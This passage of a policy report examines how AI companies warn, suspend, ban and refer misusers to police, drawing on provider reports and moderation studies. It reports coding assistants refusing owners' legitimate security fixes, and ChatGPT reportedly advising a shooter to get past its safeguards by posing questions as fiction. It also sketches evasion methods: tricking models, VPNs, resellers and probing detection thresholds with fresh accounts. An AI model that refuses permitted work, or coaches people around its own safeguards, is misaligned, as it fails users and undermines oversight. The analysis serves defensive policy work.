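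Small testing firms can apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access, but qualifying is harder for them. A firm needs an industry accreditation, a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw, or similar proof in its own name. Without one, it must have been in business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show recent work, so a consultant working alone can't qualify this way.

Many people object to having to apply at all. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to the engineer's own product. Claude Code found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer resented having to wait, hand over an ID and give up data retention exemptions when criminals can use models without safeguards. In *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a small team reports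 that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex balked at a security review of the team's own open-source project.

teiss' *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes Clement Delangue, co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who argues that all defenders need more powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". The article also explains why AI companies hesitate. In recent breaches, attackers had tricked models into believing that they were doing legitimate defensive work.

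That is a good reason to ask for proof before helping with exploits. An organisation can also supervise its staff, while nobody supervises an independent researcher. But it is a weak reason to block techtipsy's repair. Anthropic tells customers that they don't need verification to review code or patch known issues, so the block looks like a classifier error, and sending such users to an application form gives them extra work because of it.

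Verification doesn't always solve the problem either. Security professionals quoted in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) complain that even after approval, the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, argues in the article that such restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models, which they can run without approval. If they move, the provider loses legitimate customers without learning any more about who is misusing its models.

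Deployers also cannot simply pass trusted access on to their users. OpenAI forbids the use of Daybreak in customer-facing products. Anthropic lets users of some outside platforms apply through an enrolment link, but does not yet approve looser safeguards for a whole product in which customers can prompt the model. If the man with the server is a hired tester, his firm would need Red Team Access and then separate approval for client work, which takes about another week. The test may be over by then, so the software company still needs a quick check of its own.

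## Warnings and temporary suspensions

A reviewer who reads the conversation about the server may still not know whether the man has permission. A warning suits this uncertainty because it barely inconveniences an honest user, and a dishonest one learns that the company has noticed. A short suspension inconveniences an honest user more, but he gets his account back when it ends.

### How providers warn users

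When OpenAI detects problematic content in ChatGPT, it typically warns the user or blocks the answer, and it bans people only for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A warning by itself leaves the account working. OpenAI may send one for prohibited content, attempts to get round its safeguards, or misuse such as spam and phishing. Some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem, and OpenAI may permanently close the account if the user misses it.

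Companies that build on OpenAI's models usually have seven days after a warning email from OpenAI to stop the risky requests before they lose access to the model. In OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, by contrast, seven days is how long a restriction lasts. An honest deployer can use the week to find the user responsible, which is easy if it sends safety identifiers and keeps logs, and may be impossible if it does neither. Because the week also gives a dishonest deployer more time with the model, OpenAI limits the risk by holding back or stopping individual answers in the meantime. OpenAI does not publish how many risky requests trigger the email, so a deployer may not know it has a problem until the email arrives.

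Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its Usage Policy. For API customers, it bases the warnings on thresholds for the whole account. A deployer with a million users might therefore get a warning even though no single user sent more than a few bad prompts, and it would have to look for a pattern across its users. Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members whose own accounts are in good standing then see which organisation is affected when they log in, and can request a review with one click.

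### Ending chats about violence

In October 2026 OpenAI announced separate steps for people who seem preoccupied with violence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes the announcement, which was titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens in several chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the plan covers all users, not only teens.

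Ending a chat is a mild step, because the user can open another one immediately. It interrupts a conversation that may be feeding the fixation, and only a repeated pattern affects the account. But OpenAI did not define the signs it looks for, how many chats count as "multiple", or how long the temporary pause lasts. A crime novelist or someone who has survived an attack might also return to the subject day after day. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), people can still ask how attacks affected victims and how to spot warning signs. OpenAI also says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure, which leaves open whether it could lead to a pause.

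The pause is especially risky for people who are frightened by their own thoughts, because they lose a place to talk when they may need it most. OpenAI says it is working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on these interventions. It would be sensible to keep crisis contacts and a way to reach human help available on a paused account.

Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its rules on violence, and it is working on similar alerts for when it pauses an account. An alert might bring in an adult who can help, but if the flag was false, the teenager has to explain it to their parents as well as to OpenAI.

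### Do warnings change behaviour?

*Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, reports the clearest test of a warning on its own. In summer 2020, the researchers identified Twitter accounts that seemed likely to be suspended for hate speech and saved lists of their followers. After Twitter suspended some of these accounts, the researchers selected 4,327 followers who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets. They randomly assigned these followers to a control group or to one of six warning groups, whose members each received one public tweet, worded differently for each group. The tweets typically warned recipients that Twitter had suspended someone they followed, apparently for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

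Over the next week, the warnings reduced the share of hateful tweets by about 10%. The average user in the sample posted around 58 tweets a week, about four of them hateful, so the warning prevented less than one hateful tweet per user every two weeks. The effect had worn off a month later, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021).

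A polite version, which told people that they had every right to express themselves but that hate speech could get them suspended, seemed to work best, with a drop of 15% to 20%. The two messages that emphasized the consequences of a suspension seemed to work worst, and neither had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment found no statistically clear difference between the polite wording and its blunter counterpart, but polite wording is still a reasonable choice because it takes no extra effort.

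The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had set up, with about 100 followers each. A warning from Twitter might have had a larger effect, or it might have made people angry, though the researchers looked for anger at their own warnings and found none. They suggest that the warnings may have worked by making people think about their language rather than by frightening them. Twitter itself tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider an offensive reply before sending it, and 34% of those who saw it reviewed the reply or did not send it. An AI company could similarly remind a user of a rule before the model answers.

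*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), a much larger study, examined warnings that come from the platform itself. It used 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. Facebook's classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold. If a comment scored above a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned its author.

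The researchers compared comments that the classifier scored just above the deletion threshold with comments it scored just below. The people who wrote them should be much alike, except that Facebook was far more likely to delete the higher-scoring comments and warn their writers. If those writers then break fewer rules, the deletion and the warning are the likely reason. Comparing everyone who got a warning with everyone who did not would be misleading, because the first group wrote worse comments to begin with. This method is called regression discontinuity, because researchers look for a sudden jump in the outcome at the threshold.

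Facebook deleted some comments below the threshold after users reported them, and some comments above it stayed up because of other systems. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. Suppose people whose comments fall just above the threshold go on to commit an average of 0.06 fewer violations than those just below it, and crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion by 50 percentage points. The estimated effect of a deletion is then 0.06 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12 fewer violations.

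That is also roughly what the study found for first offenders (people with no recent violation), who only got a warning. In the week after the deletion, Facebook hid or deleted about half as many of their comments as it did for users just below the threshold (0.12 fewer, compared with an average of 0.23). They also posted about 4.6 fewer comments that week, but after three or four weeks there was no clear difference, so they apparently came back to Facebook and behaved better.

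This is stronger evidence than the Twitter experiment provides, but Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author at the same time, so the effect of the warning can't be isolated. Facebook had also hidden most of the comments used for comparison. Hiding by itself had no clear effect on what people did next. People may not have noticed that their comments were hidden, but Facebook also applied hiding to milder comments than it deleted.

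### Does a suspension add anything?

If someone had already broken the rules once recently, Facebook deleted the comment and also blocked them from posting for 24 hours. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues left those 24 hours out of the follow-up period because people could not break the rules while they were blocked from posting. The table shows how many fewer comments per person Facebook hid or deleted after the sanction.

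| Days after the sanction | First offenders: warning | Repeat offenders: 24-hour posting ban as well |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 fewer | 0.11 fewer |
| 14 | 0.14 fewer | 0.16 fewer |
| 21 | 0.20 fewer | 0.17 fewer (could be chance) |
| 28 | 0.19 fewer | 0.28 fewer |

Each figure is cumulative from the date of the sanction, so more than half of the four-week reduction among first offenders had come by the end of the first week. Although the groups of users differ somewhat from row to row, the effect appears to have weakened over time, but more slowly than on Twitter.

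The two columns look similar, but the posting ban may still have helped, because repeat offenders may be harder to deter and a warning alone might have had less effect on them. The estimates for repeat offenders are also much less precise, because there were fewer of them. To find out what the 24-hour ban added, Facebook would have to give some repeat offenders only a warning.

Wikipedia's moderators can temporarily block an editor, usually for a day or less. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2019) followed 6,026 editors after their first block, for conduct such as personal attacks, harassment or repeatedly undoing other people's changes. There was no significant difference in re-offending between editors blocked for up to a day and those blocked for longer. However, 30% of editors with longer blocks left the community within a month, compared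 with 24% of those with shorter blocks.

Moderators chose the length of each block, so if they gave longer blocks to people more likely to reoffend, the study could have missed a real deterrent effect. But the result fits the wider evidence that the certainty of punishment deters better than its severity, and it makes long first suspensions hard to justify. The study also counted editors as reoffending only if a moderator blocked them again, so it missed anyone who broke the rules unnoticed. By that measure 38.5% reoffended within six months, though the paper's introduction gives 18% for "established members".

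Editors' reactions to a block predicted their later behaviour better than the block's length did. Those who apologised while blocked were less likely to offend again, and those who directly challenged the moderators were more likely to. Editors also re-offended less when a moderator shortened their block, even though the typical reduction was only 22 hours. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil think this is because people follow rules more readily when they consider the enforcement fair. The data can't confirm this explanation, because moderators tend to shorten blocks for people who convincingly promise to behave, and those people might have reformed anyway.

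This evidence favours AI companies starting with suspensions of about a day when the only purpose is to deter. If a company suspends an account while waiting for someone to answer a question, the suspension should last until the answer arrives, and the company should have a deadline for reviewing it. Users should be able to retrieve their work during either kind of suspension. Anthropic lets even banned consumers export their data, although it may restrict what they can download depending on the violation.

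### From public posts to private conversations

No AI provider seems to have published a re-offence rate, the share of warned or suspended users who misuse the service again within a set period. OpenAI's October announcement contained no count of ended chats or paused accounts, as Bot Mutiny noted. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026, in early 2027 and has promised to include relevant data. Until someone publishes such rates, the case for warnings on AI services depends on studies of public posts, which differ from private conversations with a model.

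On Facebook, deleting a comment in a thread of up to 20 comments also reduced violations by the other people in it, presumably because there was less to provoke them. A conversation with a model has no audience, so an AI company gets no such benefit from stopping one user. The Twitter warnings also mentioned a suspended account that the recipient had chosen to follow, whereas ChatGPT users rarely know anyone who has lost an account. A provider could publish anonymised examples of what led to suspensions, but these are a weaker deterrent than seeing someone familiar get suspended.

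Intent is also harder for an AI company to judge. A threatening comment breaks Facebook's rules whatever its author meant to do next, but a request for help getting into a server may be legitimate. An AI company that warns everyone who makes such a request will accuse more innocent people than Facebook does.

Improvement is harder to measure for a related reason. When someone on Facebook learns to phrase comments less violently, other users benefit even if the author is as angry as ever. But an AI user who learns to phrase a request for malware less suspiciously can do the same harm with fewer flags, so a provider that counted only flags would wrongly conclude that its warning had worked.

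We also learn little from these studies about the most dangerous users. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil excluded accounts that existed only to cause trouble, and required at least a month of activity and eight comments before the first block. The Twitter sample consisted mostly of people with years of history and hundreds of followers to lose. A criminal with a week-old account is unlike the people in either sample. The findings probably apply best to careless and curious people who want to keep using the service, and there are likely many of them.

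### What to put in a warning

A useful warning names the rule, describes the conduct, explains what will happen next and tells the user how to contest it. For the man with the server, it might read like this:

> On March 3 you asked the assistant three times for help getting into a server and gave its address. We allow this only with the owner's permission. If you send us proof of permission by March 10, we will remove this warning. You can keep using the assistant, but it will not help you get into this server. If you try again without showing permission, we will suspend your account for one day. If we have misunderstood what you were doing, you can ask here for a person to review the conversation.

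Naming the rule in a notice matters most to people who did not know the rule existed. A general reference to a usage policy won't help them much, because such policies cover many subjects, from fraud to weapons. Describing the conduct lets users recognise the conversation, or realise that someone else has been using their account. The description should be specific enough for that without revealing which words triggered the classifier.

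A warning should name a next step that is modest and that the company is likely to take. Users learn to ignore warnings if the company threatens permanent bans it does not intend to carry out, and the Twitter results give no reason to emphasize how much a user could lose. The company should also state only what it knows. The invented notice describes what the man asked without calling him a hacker, and it gives him an easy way to explain himself.

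Both OpenAI and Anthropic let users contest warnings as well as suspensions. Although a warning restricts nothing, appeals against warnings are worthwhile because a false one can cause a user's first offence to be treated as a second. OpenAI gives each decision its own appeal link, so a user who gets both a warning and a suspension has to choose the link for the decision they want to contest. OpenAI also separates safety suspensions from restrictions it imposes because someone may have broken into an account. This distinction is helpful because the victim of a break-in has done nothing wrong and needs instructions for securing the account.

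A warning can't work if the user never receives it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a user reports that a suspension email referred to an earlier warning, which the user could not find in the inbox. The user claimed to use ChatGPT only for coding and suspected that the cause was a moderation bot, whose instructions listed what to delete from a chat group. Nobody has verified the account, but emails can end up in spam folders or go to the colleague who pays the bill. A company can reduce the risk by also showing the warning in the product and asking the user to acknowledge it. It should not treat a second violation as defiance unless it has some sign that the user saw the first warning.

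### When to act without a warning

A warning can tip off a serious offender. If a gang is using several accounts to extort money from hospitals, a warning to one account may lead it to abandon all of them and destroy evidence before investigators have found the victims. Someone planning to attack a particular person might respond to a warning by acting sooner. When a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates it more thoroughly, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and notifies the police if the danger to others seems imminent and credible.

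While investigators work, the company can keep refusing dangerous requests. An ordinary refusal reveals less than a warning, because filters also block requests from many innocent people. But the company must not let someone continue to get harmful help merely to learn more about him. It also needs a deadline to act or close the case, or it may end up secretly watching people it has no evidence against.

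Warnings can also reveal where detection begins. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from the vaguest to the most explicit, and the company immediately warns anyone whose request crosses a fixed line. He tries the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the line, and repeats this until he finds it. That takes at most ten attempts, and if he uses a new account for each one, no account gets a second strike.

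Human review makes it harder for attackers to learn from warnings which requests get flagged, because reviewers take a variable amount of time and dismiss some of the flags. The company can also wait and send one warning that covers several requests. But a warning that arrives a week later is less likely to remind honest users of what they did. A prompt warning seems worth the information it reveals for common, low-level violations, but may not be for cyberattacks or biological weapons, where small differences in wording may decide whether an attacker gets through.

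Even serious offences can lead to a warning. According to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts*, ChatGPT may warn or temporarily suspend people who seek child sexual abuse material, and may permanently remove them for repeated violations. Refusing to produce the material prevents the immediate harm, and OpenAI can still report a user it has warned where the law requires it. If the forum user's story is true, it also shows how an automated system could mistake a tool that removes such material for an attempt to obtain it.

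In February 2026, Google suspended Antigravity customers for connecting outside agents to the coding tool, and it skipped the warning without a good reason. One customer titled a complaint on Google's forum *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. Google had a problem with heavy use, but it could have throttled the accounts immediately and given their owners a week to disconnect the agents. There was no victim to protect, and customers who did not know the rule had no reason to hide what they were doing. A warning would have shown Google which customers were willing to stop, and Google might not have had to reverse the suspensions.

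## Bans, repeat accounts and referral to the police

After a ban, a user can open another account, buy or steal one, or move to a different service. A ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to come back and how good the other services are. In a few cases, such as when a user may be about to kill someone, closing the account isn't enough, and the company also has to decide whether to tell the police.

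### What a ban costs the user

A fraudster might earn $100 a day with the help of an AI model and pay $5 for each replacement account. If the provider takes two days to catch each account, bans cost him $2.50 a day, or 2.5% of his earnings. The provider can raise that cost by catching him sooner, closing all his accounts together or making new accounts harder to get.

| What the provider does | What he loses | How often | Cost per day |
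|---|---|---|---|
| Bans one account at a time | $5 | Every two days | $2.50 |
| Catches each account after two hours of use | $5 | Four times in an eight-hour day | $20 |
| Bans his ten accounts together | $50 | Every two days | $25 |
| Requires a verified identity | $300 | Every two days | $150 |

The last row assumes that he has to pay somebody $300 to pass the identity check for him. Identity verification is the only one of the four approaches that makes the fraud unprofitable. He may also run out of people willing to lend him their identity. Verification is weaker if he can cheaply buy or steal accounts that honest people have already verified.

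Tying bans to identity also makes mistakes more serious. A user banned by mistake can easily replace a $5 account, even if the rules forbid it, but if the ban applies to her passport, she can return only by winning an appeal. A provider should therefore have stronger evidence before banning a verified person than before closing an anonymous account.

The fraudster's $100 a day overstates what he would lose by leaving the service. If he could earn $90 a day with a free model, the provider's model would be worth only $10 a day to him. Catching him after two hours, or banning his ten accounts together, would then be enough to drive him away. The provider would have fewer bad accounts, but he would defraud people almost as much using the free model.

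### Removing whole networks

Organised groups divide their work among many accounts, so providers try to find and close all of them at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The scammers used ChatGPT to run fake dating profiles, pose as investment experts and police, and forge passports and legal notices. They also used it for office work, such as recording their workers' debts and fines.

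OpenAI banned the accounts, shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. Sharing matters because the scammers found and contacted their victims on other companies' services. OpenAI can only stop helping to write the messages, but WhatsApp may be able to close the accounts that send them.

OpenAI's reports give some examples of linked accounts but do not explain exactly how it links them. A full explanation would help scammers avoid detection. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that asked about Americans and the locations of federal buildings. The users wrote in simplified Chinese, worked mostly during business hours in mainland China and drafted emails from the same supposed consultancy in Hong Kong. Millions of people share that language and those hours, so the consultancy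 is much better evidence that the accounts were connected.

Public posts can also lead investigators to a network. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts from Russia that promoted a fake think tank in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation started with AI-generated posts on social media and led to a website full of copied academic work.

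Banning a whole network of linked accounts at once prevents its members from switching to their remaining accounts, but a mistaken link can cut off many innocent people. Students in a dormitory may share an internet connection with a fraudster, and a company's staff may share a payment card with one dishonest colleague. It would be safer to ban only the accounts where there is direct evidence of misuse and have a reviewer check the others, perhaps limiting their use more tightly in the meantime.

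Some members of a network may be victims themselves. In the Cambodian case, OpenAI found conversations that seemed to mention detention, escape attempts and people forced to work as scammers, though it could not determine any individual's situation. A ban does not free these workers, so a provider that finds such signs has a strong reason to tell authorities who can look for them.

Providers also seem to encounter some of the same groups more than once. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably from China, whose users got around OpenAI's block on the country with VPNs, which hide a user's location. An account on X that posted one group's cartoon had also posted images from an operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2025, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to prove a connection. The other group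 tried to harass Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom a previously banned ChatGPT user had also targeted.

OpenAI's first scam report, in early 2025, covered Cambodian scam operations, and such operations appeared again in its reporting in February and July 2026. These may be different gangs, but closing accounts hasn't ended the trade. Operators also prepare for enforcement. One of the Chinese groups used ChatGPT to edit an internal report on Facebook operations, which recommended creating backup accounts and keeping their activity separate to hide the coordination from Facebook.

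### Stolen and resold accounts

When a criminal uses a stolen account, a ban mainly hurts the owner, who loses saved work and perhaps a tool she needs for her job. The thief loses an account he may have bought for a few dollars. The provider can stop him just as effectively by logging out every device, cancelling the account's API keys (the secret codes that let software use the model) and restoring access once the owner proves who she is. It should also remove any strikes the thief caused.

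If a thief steals an API key from a company whose coding assistant has a million users, his requests appear to come from that company. Cancelling the key stops him, and the company can resume service with a new one. Closing the company's account would cut off all of its users, even though the company was the victim.

A change in behaviour may be the only sign that an account has been stolen, such as a sudden request for ransomware from a school's account at three in the morning. A new account has no earlier behaviour to compare against, so the provider can't detect such a change.

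Banned users can also regain access through resellers. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a November 24 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using automated hacking frameworks, designed for authorised testing, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". According to the NCSC, AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new.

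Resale makes each ban cheaper for the people who misuse the model. If a reseller has 10,000 customers and loses 500 accounts a day, at $5 each, the bans cost $2,500 a day, or 25 cents per customer. If the reseller's software automatically moves each customer to another account, the customer may not notice the ban.

Banning a reseller's accounts one by one puts little pressure on his customers. The provider may do better to find out how he gets so many accounts, for example by looking for shared payment details or a loophole in a free trial. Some of his customers may only want a discount, or may live in a country where the provider doesn't sell access, so buying from him is weak evidence that someone is planning a cyberattack.

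### What happened after Reddit's Great Ban

In June 2020, the discussion site Reddit permanently closed about 2,000 communities for promoting hate. In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) studied 16,828 core users of 15 popular ones, all of whom had commented every month from December 2019 to March 2020. They compared what these users wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before the ban and the seven months after it, using a program that scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

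Of the users who had also been active elsewhere on Reddit, 15.6% posted nothing in the seven months after the ban. Their earlier comments had a median toxicity score of 0.153, compared with 0.137 for the users who stayed. Those who stayed became about 6.6% less toxic on average. The group as a whole wrote nearly a third fewer comments outside the closed communities than before.

But toxicity scores rose by more than 0.1 points among about 5% of the users, which is over 70% of the typical user's score before the ban. Cima and colleagues suggest that these users had become resentful, and they found such users in most of the communities.

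The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of any change, including the improvement among some users, came from the ban. In any group this large, some people will become angrier over several months, and these months included an American presidential election. Some of those who seemed to leave may also have come back under new names, which the data would not show.

Reddit's action also differed from a typical AI ban because it closed forums and let many of their members keep their accounts, whereas an AI provider closes the account of someone who may have no contact with other users. Breaking up a hateful community can make it harder for its members to encourage one another. Banning a solitary user doesn't have this benefit, although banning a scam network's accounts might.

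Cima and colleagues also cite research on banned communities that moved to new platforms. Activity fell considerably after the move, but some members became more toxic and radical. If AI bans work similarly, many casual misusers will give up, while the few who find another service may be more determined than before.

### Where banned users go

A banned user can switch to a competitor, or download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where no provider can ban him. In a case from OpenAI's February report, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister with ChatGPT, but the model refused. Status reports that he also edited with ChatGPT suggested that Chinese law enforcement had later launched the campaign without it. They described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and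 Chinese models running on local computers.

But people don't always use the alternatives available to them. The two groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, though they could presumably have used a Chinese model. OpenAI could not determine why. They may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient, in which case losing it would have left them worse off.

A ban does the most good when the user's next best option is much worse. Many models can translate a scammer's messages, so banning him from one of them probably achieves little. But if only the newest models can find a certain kind of software flaw, a banned user may have to do without that ability for months. A provider could estimate the benefit of a ban by comparing how well its own model and the best open model perform the same dangerous task.

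A ban can also leave a company unaware of a threat that continues. Because the same user kept using ChatGPT for his reports, OpenAI learned that the campaign against the prime minister had apparently gone ahead. If the company had banned him as soon as the model refused to plan the campaign, it would have learned less. This is not a reason to keep helping dangerous people.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

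In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, including five students at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, and then killed herself. About 25 others were injured. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained what had happened in a letter to Canadian ministers on February 26:

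1. In June 2025, an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.
2. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".
3. The shooter also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but did not find this account until her name became public after the shooting.
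4. OpenAI then gave the second account to the police.

The letter does not state when she opened the second account or what she used it for. But it shows that the ban failed to keep her off ChatGPT, or at least that OpenAI had not found all her accounts. OpenAI promised to improve its detection of returning users and to prioritize the most dangerous ones.

The company also described more flexible referral criteria, which let reviewers refer someone who has not mentioned a target, a weapon and a time if there may still be a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules. She dated the work with outside experts on these criteria to "several months ago", which suggests it began before the shooting.

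In that case, OpenAI might have caught the mistake by applying the new criteria to recent bans. The letter does not mention such a review. A provider that lowers its threshold for referral should recheck cases that narrowly missed the old one, starting with threats to life. It can do this only if it still has the conversations.

It is impossible to know whether a referral in June would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had about eight months to investigate, but they might not have found enough to act on. It is also unclear how many similar accounts OpenAI banned around that time whose owners never hurt anyone, so this one case can't show how many people OpenAI would have reported under a better rule.

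OpenAI's own safeguards may have failed before anyone had to decide whether to refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter to the police. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones article, which reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. The article also reported that ChatGPT had advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

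### How OpenAI decides on referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published two months after the letter, describes the current process. Trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and check for patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on a violation or pass the case to colleagues for a closer look. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. In difficult cases, experts in mental health and behaviour help assess whether the risk is imminent and credible enough to report to the police.

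OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not report how many had led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. The figure could reflect more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

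Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. The law requires these reports, whereas a referral over possible violence requires someone to predict what a person will do.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

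The authorities held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put a man in jail for something he would never have done. Either way, investigators need both sides of the conversation, because a violent message could be a plan, part of a story or an answer to something the model suggested.

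### The arguments over wider referral

Supporters of wider referral can point out that the police have powers and information that an AI company lacks. They can visit a user at home, find out whether he has a gun, and learn that a neighbour has already reported him. The company may have only a few disturbing messages. If it decides that he may be dangerous, then bans him and tells nobody, it can no longer monitor him and nobody else knows there is a reason to investigate.

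Opponents of referral worry about innocent and distressed people. Someone may write about killing because they are working on a novel, are angry with an ex-husband or are frightened by thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for a person in crisis, and fear of such a visit would add to the chilling effect of logging. In some countries, a referral could put a dissident in danger from the police.

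A company cannot take back a referral to the police the way it can lift a mistaken suspension, so the threshold for referral should be high, but not so high that the company waits until someone names a victim and a date. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge had apparently not given OpenAI enough detail to meet the old test. The more flexible test seems better, provided that a person reads the whole conversation and someone with relevant expertise reviews the unclear cases.

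How the police respond also matters. If they can send a mental health worker, a mistaken referral may do little harm and could even help. If the likely response is a raid, the company should want stronger evidence. OpenAI has promised Canada a direct contact for its police and further work on criteria suited to the country. A global company could reasonably set different procedures for different countries, but it would have to ensure that users didn't lose protection because nobody had studied their local police.

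Companies also have options between a ban and a call to the police. In April, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact, whom it could notify when they might need more support. Notifying the contact could help a user who is isolated or suicidal, but it would be a poor choice when the user is threatening a relative, because the contact might be the intended victim.

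Imminence is a less useful test for biological weapons. Someone trying to make such a weapon may be months from success and have no particular target, yet waiting until the date of an attack is clear could be catastrophic. A provider could instead consider how capable the person seems, what they have already obtained and whether they have shown an intention to hurt people. A student who asks one alarming question about a virus would still not meet that standard.

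The man with the server doesn't meet any reasonable standard for referral either, because there is no sign that anyone is in physical danger. If the company later found that he had broken into a hospital's systems, it should tell the police and quickly warn the hospital, which could start protecting its patients at once.

### What Canada and the European Union require

Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced in 2026, would set rules for chatbots but would not require AI companies to report dangerous users to the police. The bill was not yet law on November 19, when experts were urging members of parliament to pass it, according to The Canadian Press' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

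Under the version of the bill that the Parliament of Canada published at first reading, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. It must also direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. The company must publish its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. It would tell the regulator the circumstances of each notification but leave them out of what it publishes.

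These disclosures would answer some of the questions that Rijo raised about OpenAI's figure. They would not show how many referrals were mistaken, because the bill does not require companies to report outcomes. The bill would make social media companies keep certain violent content for a year after removing it, but its chatbot section contains no similar duty. An AI company could therefore ban someone and delete the conversation before the police asked for it.

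Critics think even these duties could expose private conversations to the police. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill does not define which crisis services are appropriate, so the term could include the national police. But the bill requires the chatbot to direct the user to a service, not to send that service the conversation. The concern about published criteria is stronger. A company that reports few cases may look careless after an attack, so it may report more people to protect itself.

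British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

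Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they learn of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. It is less clear whether the rule covers private conversations with a chatbot, because lawmakers wrote it for services that store content on behalf of their users.

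## Setting thresholds when most flags are false

The software company with the coding assistant has a full range of enforcement measures, but it still needs rules for when to escalate from one to the next. Most of the people its detector flags will be innocent. A rule that sounds cautious, such as banning anyone flagged twice, can therefore remove far more honest users than dishonest ones.

### What one flag is worth

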